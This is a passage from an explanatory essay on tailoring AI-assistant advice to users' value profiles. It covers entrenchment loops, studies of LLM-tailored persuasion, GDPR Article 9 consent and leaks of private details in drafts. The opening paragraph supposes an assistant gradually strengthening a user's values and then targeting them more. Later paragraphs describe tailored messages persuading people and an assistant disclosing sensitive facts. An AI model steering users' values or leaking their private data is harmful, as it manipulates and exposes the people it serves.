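Entrenchment is a slower version of the same risk. Lake and colleagues suggested that each act that expresses a value strengthens it. If so, when an assistant encourages Viktor to act on his ambition, he may score higher on power the next time he takes the questionnaire, and the assistant will then select power as a target more often. This loop is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it. To test it, researchers would have to give some users value-matched advice and others ordinary advice for a year or more,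 and compare how their profiles changed.

OpenAI also says that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalization. As a safeguard, a developer could put a button beside each answer that shows the unpersonalized version. Users who pressed it would see at once if personalization had strongly tilted the answer. The button would help less with users who never press it, and the unpersonalized answer has leanings of its own.

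### Persuasion matched to a person's values

Poole and Jahanbakhsh warn that answers aligned with a person's values are probably more persuasive to that person, so an advertiser or a political campaign could also use the method that produces fitting advice. They did not measure this effect, and experiments on related kinds of tailoring have had mixed results.

Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages tailored to people's psychological profiles, including their personality traits, political ideology and moral foundations. Across several studies with 1,788 participants in total, the tailored messages were more influential than untailored ones. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 write political messages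 for 8,587 people using their demographic and political details. The messages persuaded people, but overall the tailored ones had no statistically significant advantage over the rest.

The study with the null result is the larger one, and it shows that personal data don't automatically make a message more convincing. It is weaker evidence about value profiles, because demographics are a poor substitute for values. Neither experiment used Schwartz's values, and both used models that are now old. Viktor's case also differs from a political advertisement, because he has come to the assistant for help and is more inclined to listen.

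Poole and Jahanbakhsh think no change to the method can remove the risk, because the ability to personalize can't be separated from the ability to persuade. They recommend telling users when content is tailored to their values. An honest provider can do that, and a specific label such as "this answer puts your family first because of your questionnaire" gives a user much more to argue with than a vague one saying that answers are personalized. But someone who has bought or stolen her profile to manipulate her won't provide a label, so who can get the scores matters at least as much as disclosure.

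### Consent and sensitive data

Poole and Jahanbakhsh call value profiles sensitive personal data and say they should be used only with informed consent that users can withdraw. Participants in their own study had not agreed to have their raw profiles published, so the researchers could not release them, and others can't fully check the results.

European law requires some of this. Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception applies. The obvious exception for an assistant is the user's explicit consent to a specified purpose. She must be able to withdraw that consent at any time, as easily as she gave it. Consent to the use of her scores for better advice would not cover selling them to an advertiser.

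The regulation doesn't define philosophical beliefs, so it is arguable whether a value profile reveals them. A score for stimulation seems unlikely to. A score for tradition is more likely to, since the scale asks about religious customs. The EU's Court of Justice also ruled in 2022 that Article 9 can cover data from which someone could indirectly deduce sensitive information. Values are a poor guide to how one person votes, but a user could still be harmed if an employer drew the wrong conclusion from them. A cautious developer would treat the whole profile as protected.

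Consent is harder to obtain for values that an assistant infers from conversation than for questionnaire scores. A user who agrees to chat about spreadsheets has not explicitly consented to the assistant estimating how much she cares about tradition, and she can't easily withdraw an estimate she has never seen.

An assistant can also leak information in what it writes. Cornelißen describes OpenAI's example of a user who once told the model that she was pregnant. The model must not mention the pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues. Likewise, if Maya asks for help with an email to her new employer, the draft shouldn't suggest that she puts her family before her career.

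Maya's conversations describe her father's fall and growing frailty. He never agreed to the use of this information, and Article 9 protects health data too. Cornelißen advises teams to keep other people's personal data out of an assistant's memory altogether. Following this advice strictly would protect his privacy, but Maya would have to explain his situation again each time she asked about the job.
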